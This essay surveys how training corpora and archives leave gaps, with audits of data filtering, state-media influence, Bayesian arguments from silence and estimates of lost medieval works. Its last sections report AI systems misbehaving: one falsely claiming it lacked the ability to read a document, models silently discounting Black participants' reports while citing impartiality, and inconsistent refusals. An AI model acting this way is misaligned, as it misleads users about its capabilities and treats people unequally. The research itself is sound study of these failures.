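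*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, counts mentions of groups as well as names. It examines 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It had flagged 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these rates do not show what share of all such mentions a corpus loses. The list also flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a classifier for hateful language flagged 0.4%. A gap that wide suggests that one type of page, probably sexual advertising, dominates that part of the sample.

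Two annotators then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The flagged sentences they would have kept included one praising a fictional drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera and another, which the Dolma classifier flagged, explaining how doctors examine a wart. The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general, since both annotators were linguistics students and the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

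For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can run such an audit. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found that few recent ones gave enough detail to reproduce the filtering. The reports for GPT-4 and an early Claude model did not mention any filtering for harmful content.

### Text that other text swamps

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify where each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 came from. They assigned 1.33 billion to British English and 546 to Chichewa in Malawi. Some Chichewa pages are probably among the three quarters of documents they could not assign to a region, but even a hundred times the 546 identified would be a tiny share of the corpus. Training lowers a model's average surprisal over the whole corpus, and predicting Chichewa slightly worse barely raises that average. Developers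 can repeat rare text to give it more weight, but repeating those 546 documents a thousand times adds no new information.

Small collections are also lopsided. In about a third of the language-and-region pairs that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined closely, more than half the documents came from a single website. A model trained on those documents may learn one site's habits as if they were typical of the whole country.

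### The archivists' case for provenance

To avoid this sort of confusion, archivists have long preserved a record's provenance, which is the history of who made it, in the course of what work, and who has kept it since. They keep one creator's records together, in the order the creator left them, because each record is easier to understand alongside the others. Nicolasa de las Nieves's confession, for example, makes sense as part of a tribunal's proceedings about an offence against marriage, but would mislead readers if it were separated from them and read as autobiography.

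Software that prepares a corpus reduces each page to plain text, deletes duplicates and shuffles what remains. Deas and colleagues note that a hip-hop lyric goes into training with no label identifying it as one. Even a document's country is hard to recover. Using only web addresses, Al Ghussin and colleagues could label 26% of documents. In a sample of their most confident labels, 41% matched the region stated on the page.

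Some archivists now include more than a record's creator in its provenance. The fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. According to the archival scholar Tom Nesmith, the journal's provenance includes the Aboriginal practice of writing on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, and the family that preserved the journal. An "author" field in a database would not record any of these.

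Desai and colleagues want developers to record what they excluded and why, and to build search tools like the one for ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages. They also suggest asking the people a text describes to help decide what counts as toxic, though they concede that this adds work for communities that are already burdened. These measures would let someone see that a corpus had no school diaries in it, or that most of its text about a region came from one website, but they would not recover diaries that had been lost.

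### Chance loss, structural omission and suppression

If a server fails on the night of a crawl, the crawl misses its pages by chance, whoever wrote them, while the missing school diaries are a structural omission. C4's blocklist is structural because it works by a fixed rule, and also suppressive because C4's makers already had the pages it removed. Crawling again may recover pages lost by chance, but filling a structural gap takes new sources. Suppression ends when somebody lifts the rule, and a version of C4 without the blocklist exists.

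Omissions caused by press censorship are hard to classify. A government stops journalists from publishing critical reporting, so the training corpus lacks that reporting and repeats the official account many times. Nobody removes the reporting from the corpus or trains the model to keep quiet about it. The government suppressed the journalists, but for the model the result is a structural omission, with confident official text in place of a visible gap.

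Small languages are the most exposed to state media. According to Li and colleagues, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages nearly 60% of those pages come from controlled outlets. In Chinese, state media's share is only 0.2% because there is so much other text. That other text may also reflect official influence, since private sites can reprint official reports or avoid forbidden subjects.

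*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit across countries in which models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational, and such countries differ in many other ways. Their work on China is stronger evidence because it includes an experiment. In that experiment, as Li and colleagues summarize it, further pretraining on state-coordinated Chinese text made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Each model used the same parameters for both languages, so it presumably contained the less flattering material but was less likely to produce it when asked in Chinese.

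Searching the web does not remove the problem. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that, within the same set of outlets, state-controlled media received 16.7% of AI systems' citations when the question was in a country's own language and 6.0% when it was in English.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered their Russian-language data by topic to keep out state propaganda. One pro-Russian network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data. But filtering by topic may also discard what exiled journalists and ordinary Russians wrote about the war. The model would then repeat less propaganda but might also know less about Russians who opposed it.

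### Whether more data cures the problem

More data helps when records are lost at random, but not when some groups' records are lost more often than others'. Suppose servants wrote 10% of the letters in a town and employers wrote the rest. If half of all letters vanish at random, servants wrote about 10% of those that remain, and a larger collection will come closer to the true figure. If instead half of the employers' letters survive but only 5% of the servants' do, the servants' share falls to (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1%. Gathering ten times as many letters in the same way will still give about 1%.

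Al Ghussin and colleagues found by accident that a gap can come from sampling or from the corpus itself. An early version of their audit sampled only about one fiftieth of the English text, and the whole Caribbean seemed to lack material on every cultural topic they checked. That gap closed in the full corpus. English text from the affected regions grew roughly fifty-fold, because the sampling had discarded English text regardless of origin. Text in those regions' other main languages did not grow at all, because the sample had already included everything the corpus had. In the full corpus, every pairing of a topic with a large world region had at least 50 documents, which is a low bar. Gaps remained for individual languages within individual countries, and Chichewa in Malawi fell short on all 14 topics.

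Larger collections don't seem to be getting more balanced, either. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit in which South American material made up less than 0.2% of datasets on average, with no sign of improvement. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of where language datasets come from, found that covering a language does not mean covering the countries where people speak it. Since the mid-2024 wave of opt-outs, each new English crawl has added state media overwhelmingly from controlled outlets.

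A larger corpus can still help, because a model learns from the number of documents as well as from their share. Ten times as many servants' letters would teach it more about servants, even if they still made up only 1% of the total. This works only while there are more letters to find. Khanna and Li argue that more scraping of Javanese text is no substitute for the keyboards and spell-checkers that would let people write more of it.

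### What training on model output does to rare material

Models can write a practically unlimited supply of new text, but training on it tends to remove rare material first, one of several effects that researchers call model collapse. Suppose that a form makes up one in a thousand words of a certain type, and that a model which has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 such words. The chance that the form never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the next model trains only on that output, that model is unlikely to produce the form. Common forms are almost never lost this way. Many systems also favour likely wordings, which speeds up the loss.

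Vanmassenhove gives an example from machine translation, in which systems translating the English word "president" into French chose the masculine *président* too often. When researchers trained systems repeatedly on such output, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Outside the laboratory, new models also train on text written by people, which can restore rare forms, so how much diversity survives depends on the mix of human and machine text.

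The mixture is worst where people's own text is scarce. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 language-and-region pairs whose documents all came from one website, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. Annotators thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and that most of those did not look like human writing.

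The same thing could now happen to Setsuko's diary. Sand's online article quotes two sentences Setsuko wrote and several phrases Gemini made up for her. A crawler that copies the page will collect both.

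## When silence in a record is evidence

An argument from silence is an inference that something did not happen, based on its absence from the record. Someone who searched the web for Setsuko S.'s diary, found nothing and concluded that she never kept one would be wrong, because the diary exists but is not online. But someone who has heard no news of the Eiffel Tower collapsing and concludes that it is still standing is almost certainly right, as the philosopher Sanford Goldberg points out in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022).

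The cases differ in their recording probability, the chance that an event of a given kind would appear in the record if it happened. Reporters would cover the fall of the tower within minutes, but hardly anyone outside a schoolgirl's family had a reason to publish her diary. Most work on arguments from silence is about how high this probability has to be and how anyone could know it.

### Lange's three conditions

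In 1966, John Lange published one of the few full studies of silence as historical evidence. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) summarizes the conditions that Lange gathered from handbooks of historical method. The event must be missing from a surviving document whose author meant to list every event of that kind and could not have overlooked this one.

Few documents meet all three conditions. A plantation register looks like a complete list, but planters waited to enter newborns, so it fails the second condition for children who died young.

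Lange did not want to discard every argument that falls short, because that would also discard a good deal of reasonable history. He thought such arguments could be suggestive but never conclusive, and that historians had to judge each one individually.

Duncan's example is the Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. The stable dog did not bark, and Holmes infers that the thief was somebody it knew. Duncan points out that the dog could have been asleep, or drugged like the stableboy. Holmes also has no witness to the dog's silence. He infers it because nobody mentioned a bark, so one argument from silence rests on another. Watson and the police inspector accept it anyway, which Duncan attributes to Holmes's authority. He thinks real arguments of this kind also depend heavily on the standing of the expert who makes them. That seems right about how people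 come to accept these arguments, but it is less help in deciding whether the expert is right.

### The Bayesian form

Timothy McGrew's 2014 article on the argument from silence breaks the expert's judgement into parts that other people can dispute. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains and extends the method. It applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let P(H) be the probability one gives to an event before consulting the record, and let *r* be the recording probability. If the event happened, the chance of finding no mention of it is 1 − *r*. If it did not happen, silence is practically certain, provided that people seldom record things that never took place. The probability of the event, given silence, is then

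P(H | silence) = P(H)(1 − *r*) / [P(H)(1 − *r*) + 1 − P(H)]

Take an event that seems as likely as not, so that P(H) is 0.5. With a recording probability of 0.9, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the bottom is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, which gives about 0.09. With a recording probability of 0.05, the result is 0.475 / 0.975, or about 0.49, and the silence has changed almost nothing. The starting belief also matters a great deal:

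| Recording probability | Belief after silence, starting from 0.5 | Belief after silence, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Some servants in eighteenth-century London almost certainly resented their employers. Someone who believes this, and knows that servants' letters rarely survive, should hardly change their mind if they find no complaints.

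Silence from many people is much stronger evidence than silence from one only if their chances of leaving a record are independent. London had thousands of servants, and if each of 5,000 maids had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a written complaint, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Complete silence would then be strong evidence that they were content. But if families regularly threw out their servants' letters, all the complaints would be missing for the same reason, and 5,000 silences would be little more evidence than one. Structural omissions work the same way, so the size of a silent group shouldn't count for much until readers have ruled out a common cause.

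McGrew estimates *r* from three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event, that an author who noticed it would have written it down, and that the writing would have survived so that historians know of it today. Their product is a minimum for *r*, since the event might have left evidence by some other route. If each probability is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence lowers a belief of 0.5 to 0.21. If each is 0.67, still more likely than not, the product is only 0.30, and the belief falls only to 0.41.

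Milstead applies this to a Victorian dispute about the Bible. In *Supernatural Religion*, Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a bishop in the first half of the second century, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius never reported Papias mentioning them. Eusebius was a church historian who wrote nearly two centuries later and had access to many works now lost. As the scholar J. B. Lightfoot objected, Cassels was inferring what Papias knew from what Eusebius did not report. Such an argument needs six probabilities, three for each man. If all six are 0.95, Eusebius's silence lowers the probability that Papias knew the Gospels from 0.5 to 0.21. If all six are 0.6, the probability falls only to 0.49.

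Both bishops were well placed to know which gospels the church accepted, and Milstead puts the probability that each would have noticed between 0.8 and 0.95. It is less certain that Eusebius would have written it down. Lightfoot could check this because some of the works Eusebius described still exist. In one, a letter, Clement of Rome refers to Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Eusebius noted that Clement borrowed from the Letter to the Hebrews, whose place in the Bible was disputed, but left out the reference to Corinthians, an undisputed book. So he evidently did not report every use of an accepted book. If the chance that he would have reported this one was 0.2, the product of all the probabilities cannot exceed 0.2, and silence cannot lower a belief of 0.5 below 0.44, however well informed the two bishops were.

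Without such a check, people can badly misjudge what a writer would have mentioned. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in two long letters but did not mention that it destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum. Most readers would have put the recording probability near 1, but Pliny was writing about his uncle's death and his own escape.

Lange doubted that historians could find real numbers for such one-off events and expected them to keep relying on hunches. Duncan similarly objects that Bayes' theorem can't produce a number unless somebody puts numbers in. This is true, but a rough limit is often enough. A historian who is sure only that *r* is below a half knows that silence cannot lower a belief from 0.5 to below a third.

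Archaeologists can often infer more from finding nothing. People who live in one place for a generation leave a lot of broken pottery, and pottery lasts. If a careful dig has an 80% chance of finding traces of a settlement that existed, finding none lowers the probability that there was one from 0.5 to 0.17. Walking over the same field might have only a 20% chance, in which case finding nothing would lower the probability only to 0.44. Nomads carry few things and leave little behind, so even a careful dig may miss them.

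### "I would have heard about it by now"

Readers of the news argue from silence all the time, and Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) takes its title from the way they do it. Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out five conditions that Goldberg places on such reasoning before it can count as knowledge:

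1. Some source is disposed to report on matters of this kind.
2. That source reliably uncovers and publishes them.
3. Enough time has passed for it to have done so.
4. The reader has come across no such report.
5. The reader would have come across a report if there had been one.

If someone in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States, they can safely dismiss the claim if the *New York Times* hasn't reported it. Bayruns García contrasts this with the imagined case of Jim, a white factory worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A co-worker tells Jim that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no good reason. Jim rejects this, partly because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the example, the police do treat Black drivers this way, and Jim hasn't heard about it because of racial injustice in his society.

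Bayruns García describes two ways this can happen. Prejudice makes newsrooms less likely to uncover and report such stories, so the second condition fails. The structure of an unjust society also makes the stories less likely to reach people who don't already know about them, so the fifth condition fails too. Jim reasons as if *r* were 0.9 when it may be closer to 0.05. He also had a witness, and he let a silence that was worthless as evidence outweigh what the man told him.

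Goldberg describes a well-informed friend who made the same mistake about good news. When told that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, the friend denied it, saying he would have heard about it. Goldberg suspects this was partly due to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how true or common something is by how easily it comes to mind. When no report contradicts the first thing that comes to mind, people tend to go on believing it.

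Absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) argue in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that it can justify disbelief if, for a high proportion of claims, a person who relies on the source has evidence for a claim if and only if it is true. A newspaper can meet this condition for wars and baseball transfers but fail it for traffic stops. The probability that a training corpus records an event also varies by subject. It might be close to 1 for general elections in Britain since 1950 and close to 0 for what people said to each other in Javanese last week.

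### Closed and open worlds

Database designers have to decide what a program should conclude when it looks something up and finds nothing. If a railway timetable lists no 3.15 to Oxford, a program can safely answer that there isn't one, because the company means to list every train. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter called this rule the closed-world assumption, under which anything the database does not contain is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown.

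The two assumptions are the extreme cases of the Bayesian formula. Under the closed-world assumption, *r* is 1 and silence disproves a claim, while under the open-world assumption, *r* is 0 and silence doesn't change belief. Most records fall somewhere between, so a program that applies either rule to everything will sometimes be wrong. The closed-world rule would conclude that people have no children whenever nobody has entered any. The open-world rule could not conclude that a head of state was never an Olympic swimmer, even if a long and carefully checked entry didn't mention it.

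The problem is serious for knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store each fact as a subject, a relation and a value (for example, "Johann Sebastian Bach, child, Carl Philipp Emanuel Bach"). In 2013, Luis Galárraga and colleagues proposed a compromise called the partial completeness assumption. The program treats the list of values for a subject and relation as complete if the knowledge base has at least one, and treats the answer as unknown if it has none. This works well for birthplaces, since everyone has only one, but badly for children. Bach had twenty, and the program would treat a list of only the famous composers among them as complete.

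In later work, Galárraga and colleagues had people judge whether particular entries were complete, then used those judgements to train software that predicts the completeness of other entries from signs such as how well known the subject is. Paramita Mirza and colleagues instead extracted numbers from Wikipedia's text. If an article mentions a couple's three children and the knowledge base lists two, one is missing. Wikidata's editors can also mark a relation as having no value, which, unlike a blank, records that somebody looked and there was nothing to enter.

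All of these methods estimate *r* for one relation at a time and depend on human checking or a second source. They also require an existing entry, so they cannot help with a London housemaid who has none.

### Estimating a gap from inside the record

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a record by looking at how often things appear in it. Alan Turing developed one such method during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good later published it. Suppose a historian notes the patient's trade in each of 1,000 entries in a hospital's admissions book, and 120 trades appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next entry will name a trade not yet seen is 120 / 1,000, or 12%.

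To see why, we can set aside each of the 1,000 entries in turn and check whether its trade appears among the other 999. It is missing for exactly the 120 entries whose trade appears once, or 12% of the time, so the next entry in the book should have roughly a 12% chance of naming a new trade. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea to derive their minimum error rate for birthdays that appear once in a corpus.

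The 12% is a share of future entries, not a count of missing trades. A dozen fairly common trades or several hundred very rare ones could account for it.

A historian with two incomplete lists of a population can estimate how many people are on neither. For example, a village might have a tax roll with 60 names and a militia list with 50, with 20 people on both. The tax roll then includes 40% of the people on the militia list. If they were as likely as other villagers to be on the tax roll, it also includes about 40% of the whole village, which gives an estimated population of 60 / 0.4 = 150. The two lists together name 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 people, so an estimated 60 are on neither. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, by marking a catch, releasing it and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

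The estimate assumes that the village did not change between the two lists, that the historian can match names correctly, and that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Historical lists often break the last assumption. Imagine 100 householders, each with a 50% chance of appearing on either list, and 100 lodgers, each with a 10% chance. Each list will have about 50 + 10 = 60 names, and about 25 + 1 = 26 people will be on both. The method gives 60 × 60 / 26, or about 138 people, when there are 200. Almost everyone on both lists is a householder, so the overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. Adding a third list lets statisticians model some of this dependence, but they still have to make an assumption about the people who are on none of the lists.

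### How much medieval fiction has disappeared

Ecologists who survey a forest miss some species, and they estimate how many they missed from the number they saw only once or twice. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to medieval stories of knights and heroes, treating each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* traces the idea to a conversation in which Folgert Karsdorp compared lost literature to tracking living species.

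A medieval story is lost only when its last copy disappears. Manuscripts disappeared in many ways besides library fires. Parchment is tough, so people cut up old books to strengthen the spines of new ones, make tailors' measures or pack meat. Part of one Norse collection survives because somebody used it to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

The researchers counted 799 works in six languages, surviving in 3,648 manuscripts, many of them fragments. Of these works, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. They then used a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, one of the paper's authors. If *f₁* is the number of works with one copy and *f₂* the number with two, the number with none is at least about *f₁*² / 2*f₂*. Here that is 326² / 286, or roughly 371, which makes about 1,170 works in all. (The full formula includes a correction that changes this by about a tenth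 of a work.)

The formula is easiest to understand if every work has the same expected number of surviving copies, λ. The numbers of works with no copies, one copy and two copies are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number of lost works therefore equals the square of the number with one copy, divided by twice the number with two. In reality some works had far better chances of survival than others, which makes the true number of lost works higher, so the formula gives a minimum.

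By this estimate, about 68% of the works survive, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 74%. For manuscripts, the researchers calculated how many more someone would have to discover to find every missing work at least once. This gives a total of about 40,600 manuscripts, of which 9% survive.

| Language | Surviving works | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
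|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| German | 128 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| French | 222 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| All six | 799 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

A very different method gives the 9% some support. Historians who checked which books in medieval library catalogues still exist had estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts from the Holy Roman Empire survive. But the catalogues are few, come from protected collections, and often omit cheap books, so they could underrepresent the same books as the surviving manuscripts do.

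Pooling the languages also makes the loss look smaller. Applying the formula to each language separately and adding the results gives about 1,290 works instead of 1,170, because the well-preserved Irish and German works no longer offset the poorly preserved English ones. Similar differences could exist within a language, say between luxury and cheap copies, but nobody has separated them out.

Kestemont and colleagues found that Irish and Icelandic literature also fared better because the manuscripts were spread fairly evenly over the works. French had a few stories in a great many copies and many stories in very few, so losing the same share of manuscripts wiped out more French stories. The size of a record is therefore a poor guide to how much variety it has kept.

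### People whom no list could have recorded

Many medieval stories also circulated by word of mouth. Kestemont and colleagues leave these out because their method counts manuscripts. Their estimate would be 1,170 whether fifty tales or five thousand were only ever told aloud, because none of those tales could have added to the number of works with one or two copies.

The same is true of the two lists from the village. Suppose that besides the 150 people who had some chance of being on them, there were 150 farm servants who paid no tax of their own and whom the militia never called up. The lists still have 60 and 50 names, with 20 on both, so the estimate is still 150, half the real population. Checking more tax rolls and militia lists wouldn't help, because it would only shrink the gap between the names found and the estimate. The record would look more complete while half the village was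 still missing.

The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way for patients the hospital turned away, because the 12% applies to the next entry in the admissions book. If the hospital refused to admit servants with fevers, the historian could read to the last page without learning how many it refused. All these methods measure how thoroughly someone has sampled what could get into the record, so they cannot show what the record-keepers were unable or unwilling to include.

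### Data missing not at random

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. A historian studying servants' letters, some of which complain about an employer, can ignore purely random losses. If damp ruined more letters in one parish than in another, the surviving letters underrepresent the damp parish, but a historian who knows how many letters each parish originally had can give those from the damp parish more weight. Rubin's condition, which he called missing at random, covers this case too, because once the parish is known, a letter's survival does not depend on what it said.

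The condition fails if employers burned the letters that complained about them. Statisticians now call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance that a piece of information is missing depends on the information itself, even after accounting for everything on record.

Suppose servants in one town wrote 1,000 letters, 400 of them complaints. If one in ten complaints and six in ten of the other letters survived, the archive would hold 40 complaints among 400 letters, or 10%. In a second town, only 100 of 1,000 letters were complaints, and every letter had a 40% chance of surviving. This would also leave 40 complaints among 400 letters. The two archives could be identical word for word, even though servants in the first town complained four times as often. No calculation on the letters alone can show which town they came from.

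A historian can still work out what each assumption implies. If complaints survived as often as other letters, they made up 10% of the original letters. If they survived half as often, they made up 18%, and if they survived a sixth as often, 40%. To choose between these, the historian needs outside knowledge of how the record came to be, such as whether employers opened their servants' post or who cleared out the house when the family sold it.

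With that kind of knowledge, a historian can even estimate how many children are missing from records like the plantation registers. Suppose a register lists 80 children, and the historian knows from the overseer's letters that he entered each child only on its first birthday. If a third of infants on such estates died before then, about 120 were born and 40 were never entered. But neither the overseer's habit nor the death rate is in the register. To get the death rate, the historian would need something like the books of a neighbouring estate where the overseer recorded every birth on the day.

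## Whether models treat gaps in the record as fact

Suppose an estate had 120 births, but its overseer's register lists only 80 children. A language model trained on that register can go wrong in three ways. It may have learned from histories of slavery that overseers delayed their entries, but still answer "80" unless asked about the delay. It may fill the gap with what is common elsewhere, such as a few infant deaths at a modern rate. Or it may state that the estate had no other births. All three could look like a model "absorbing" the omissions in its training data, but each would take different evidence to show.

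Knowledge that a model leaves out by default is the easiest to demonstrate. If the model correctly supplies the missing material when asked a follow-up question that does not contain it, the material was already in its parameters. To show that a model fills gaps with the majority case or the present, a researcher needs an independent source for the truth and has to find that the errors lean one way, since errors in all directions suggest plain ignorance. Denial is the hardest to demonstrate, because the researcher has to mix real events that hardly anyone recorded with invented ones and let the model answer "I don't know". If the model rejects the real events as firmly as the invented ones, it is treating the lack of a record as proof that an event did not happen.

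### Why text leaves out the ordinary

Some gaps exist because people seldom write down what everybody knows, rather than because of power or lost papers. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call the resulting mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. That text describes people as late 15 times as often as it describes them as on time.

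Their figures for crashes in the United States in 2006 are a good worked example. The last column divides the number of mentions by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Motorcycles crashed about 1,200 times as often as planes, but a program that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would estimate that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles. The last column is only a rough guide because the text also covers other years and countries, but this mismatch can hardly explain such a large difference.

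Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. Speakers leave out what listeners can work out, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they dwell on what people find interesting. A program that reasons from such text can reach absurd conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its entries for earlier times covered only famous people.

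Early neural language models made the distortion worse. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to various actions with how often people really do them. Unlike simple word counts, the models gave some weight even to actions that the text never mentioned. But they exaggerated rare events so much that all three were further from the real frequencies than the word counts were. BERT overestimated how often people die, possibly because it had learned from Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people.

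Larger models are much better at naming objects' typical colours, which text often leaves out. In Google's collection of scanned books, for example, "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana", because writers rarely need to say that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik and colleagues collected people's judgements of the typical colours of 521 objects and concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models that learn only from text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), and the results contradicted that conclusion. For objects with one usual colour, choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in the books gives the right answer 44% of the time, and RoBERTa managed 43%. After five examples, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82%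 and Google's largest PaLM model 81%.

Gordon and Van Durme had already suggested that missing facts might be found in what sentences presuppose. "Both my legs hurt", for example, presupposes that people have two legs, and a large model can pick up many such hints. But this works only for facts that writers shared and took for granted. Employers in eighteenth-century London did not share their servants' opinions and had little reason to presuppose them, so a model's success with bananas is weak evidence about how it handles gaps in an archive.

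Making models larger has helped less with pictures. People hardly ever mention in a caption what a photograph doesn't show. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that read images can choose, from four captions, the one that correctly names a property an object lacks. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 22% and its o1 model, the best tested, scored 65%, while people got everything right. Making one family of models and its training data larger barely helped. The newest models in the test date from 2024, so current ones may do better. When the researchers asked people to mention, among other things, what a picture did not show, the share of captions with a negation rose from 2% to 52%. The captioners could always have supplied this information but had seen no reason to.

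### Knowledge that a model does not volunteer

Language models can behave much like those captioners. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Waddington (2026) describes asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. Waddington chose the topic because it is uncontroversial. All four gave detailed, well-organised answers, but none mentioned Indigenous forest management, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively. A newer model left out the same thing in March 2026. When asked why, each model apologised and supplied the missing material but gave no reason. After a second challenge, one model explained that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework".

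The models could supply the material, so they left it out by default rather than from ignorance. Waddington calls the failure "structural absence", but it differs from a structural omission in a corpus, which would have left the models with nothing to supply. The follow-up question also weakened the test by telling the models that they had left something out. A model that accepts any accusation might also apologise for omitting an invented forestry tradition, and then describe it.

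The models' explanation deserves little weight, since it is only more generated text and such explanations are unreliable. Waddington reports, for example, that in April 2026 ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 but drew one from 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. It explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology.

The sample is also very small. Waddington gives no total number of prompts, and the forestry test, as described, consists of one question put to four models and later to a fifth. Even if models omitted Indigenous practice only 55% of the time, all five answers would omit it about one time in twenty. Any short account of forestry also has to leave out nearly everything. Showing that models omit Indigenous practice more often than they should would require comparing it with other subjects that get as much attention in the research.

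Waddington sorts the failures from sessions with seven AI systems into four types:

- **Structural absence**: the answer omits a whole body of knowledge, as with the forests.
- **Governed suppression**: one system began to read the record of a conference Hitler held in November 1939, identified its title and date, then stopped and claimed that it lacked the ability.
- **Representational distortion**: the knowledge is present but comes out wrong. One system described the antisemitic caricatures on a German election poster as idealised "Aryans".
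- **Epistemic instability**: the system invents facts or changes its account. Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart.

Suppression can be much less obvious than a system refusing to read a document. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Each model saw one chip, and a participant told it about another. The model had to estimate how reliable the participant was. An estimate of one half makes the report no more informative than a coin toss.

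Suppose a chip is drawn from one of two equally likely urns, one with 70% red chips and the other with 70% blue. If a participant who is right 80% of the time reports a red chip, the probability that it came from the mostly red urn should rise from 50% to 62%. A model that assumes the participant is right half the time leaves it at 50%. In the setting with the widest gap, the model did this for 46% of participants whom the prompt described as Black and 9% of those it described as white. The models' explanations often cited impartiality. When models did assess participants, they rated the Black ones as slightly more reliable, so an audit that excluded the cases without an assessment would have missed the problem. The information the models ignored was in the prompt, not missing from an archive or corpus. Arnold and colleagues blame its omission on training meant to prevent discrimination.

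### Filling the gap with the majority or the present

Talkie, a language model of pre-1931 English, uses a narrow corpus to represent a whole period. Levine and colleagues trained it on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States, and used mainly English texts so that they could check documents in a language they knew well. They plan to add other languages, partly for more diverse perspectives, and warn that the model reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive text. To teach it to converse, they began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other reference works. Etiquette manuals describe how respectable people ought to behave, so this step may have further narrowed the range of voices the model reproduces.

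Polay, Farr and Jack, in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (July 2026), argue that white, male and elite writers probably dominate talkie's training corpus. The corpus appears to contain no handwritten sources, and the team has not released a list of its contents. When Polay and colleagues asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no, because "Black and white should be kept separate". The project advertises talkie as "an LM from 1930", and they fear that casual users will mistake answers like this for what people in general believed at the time.

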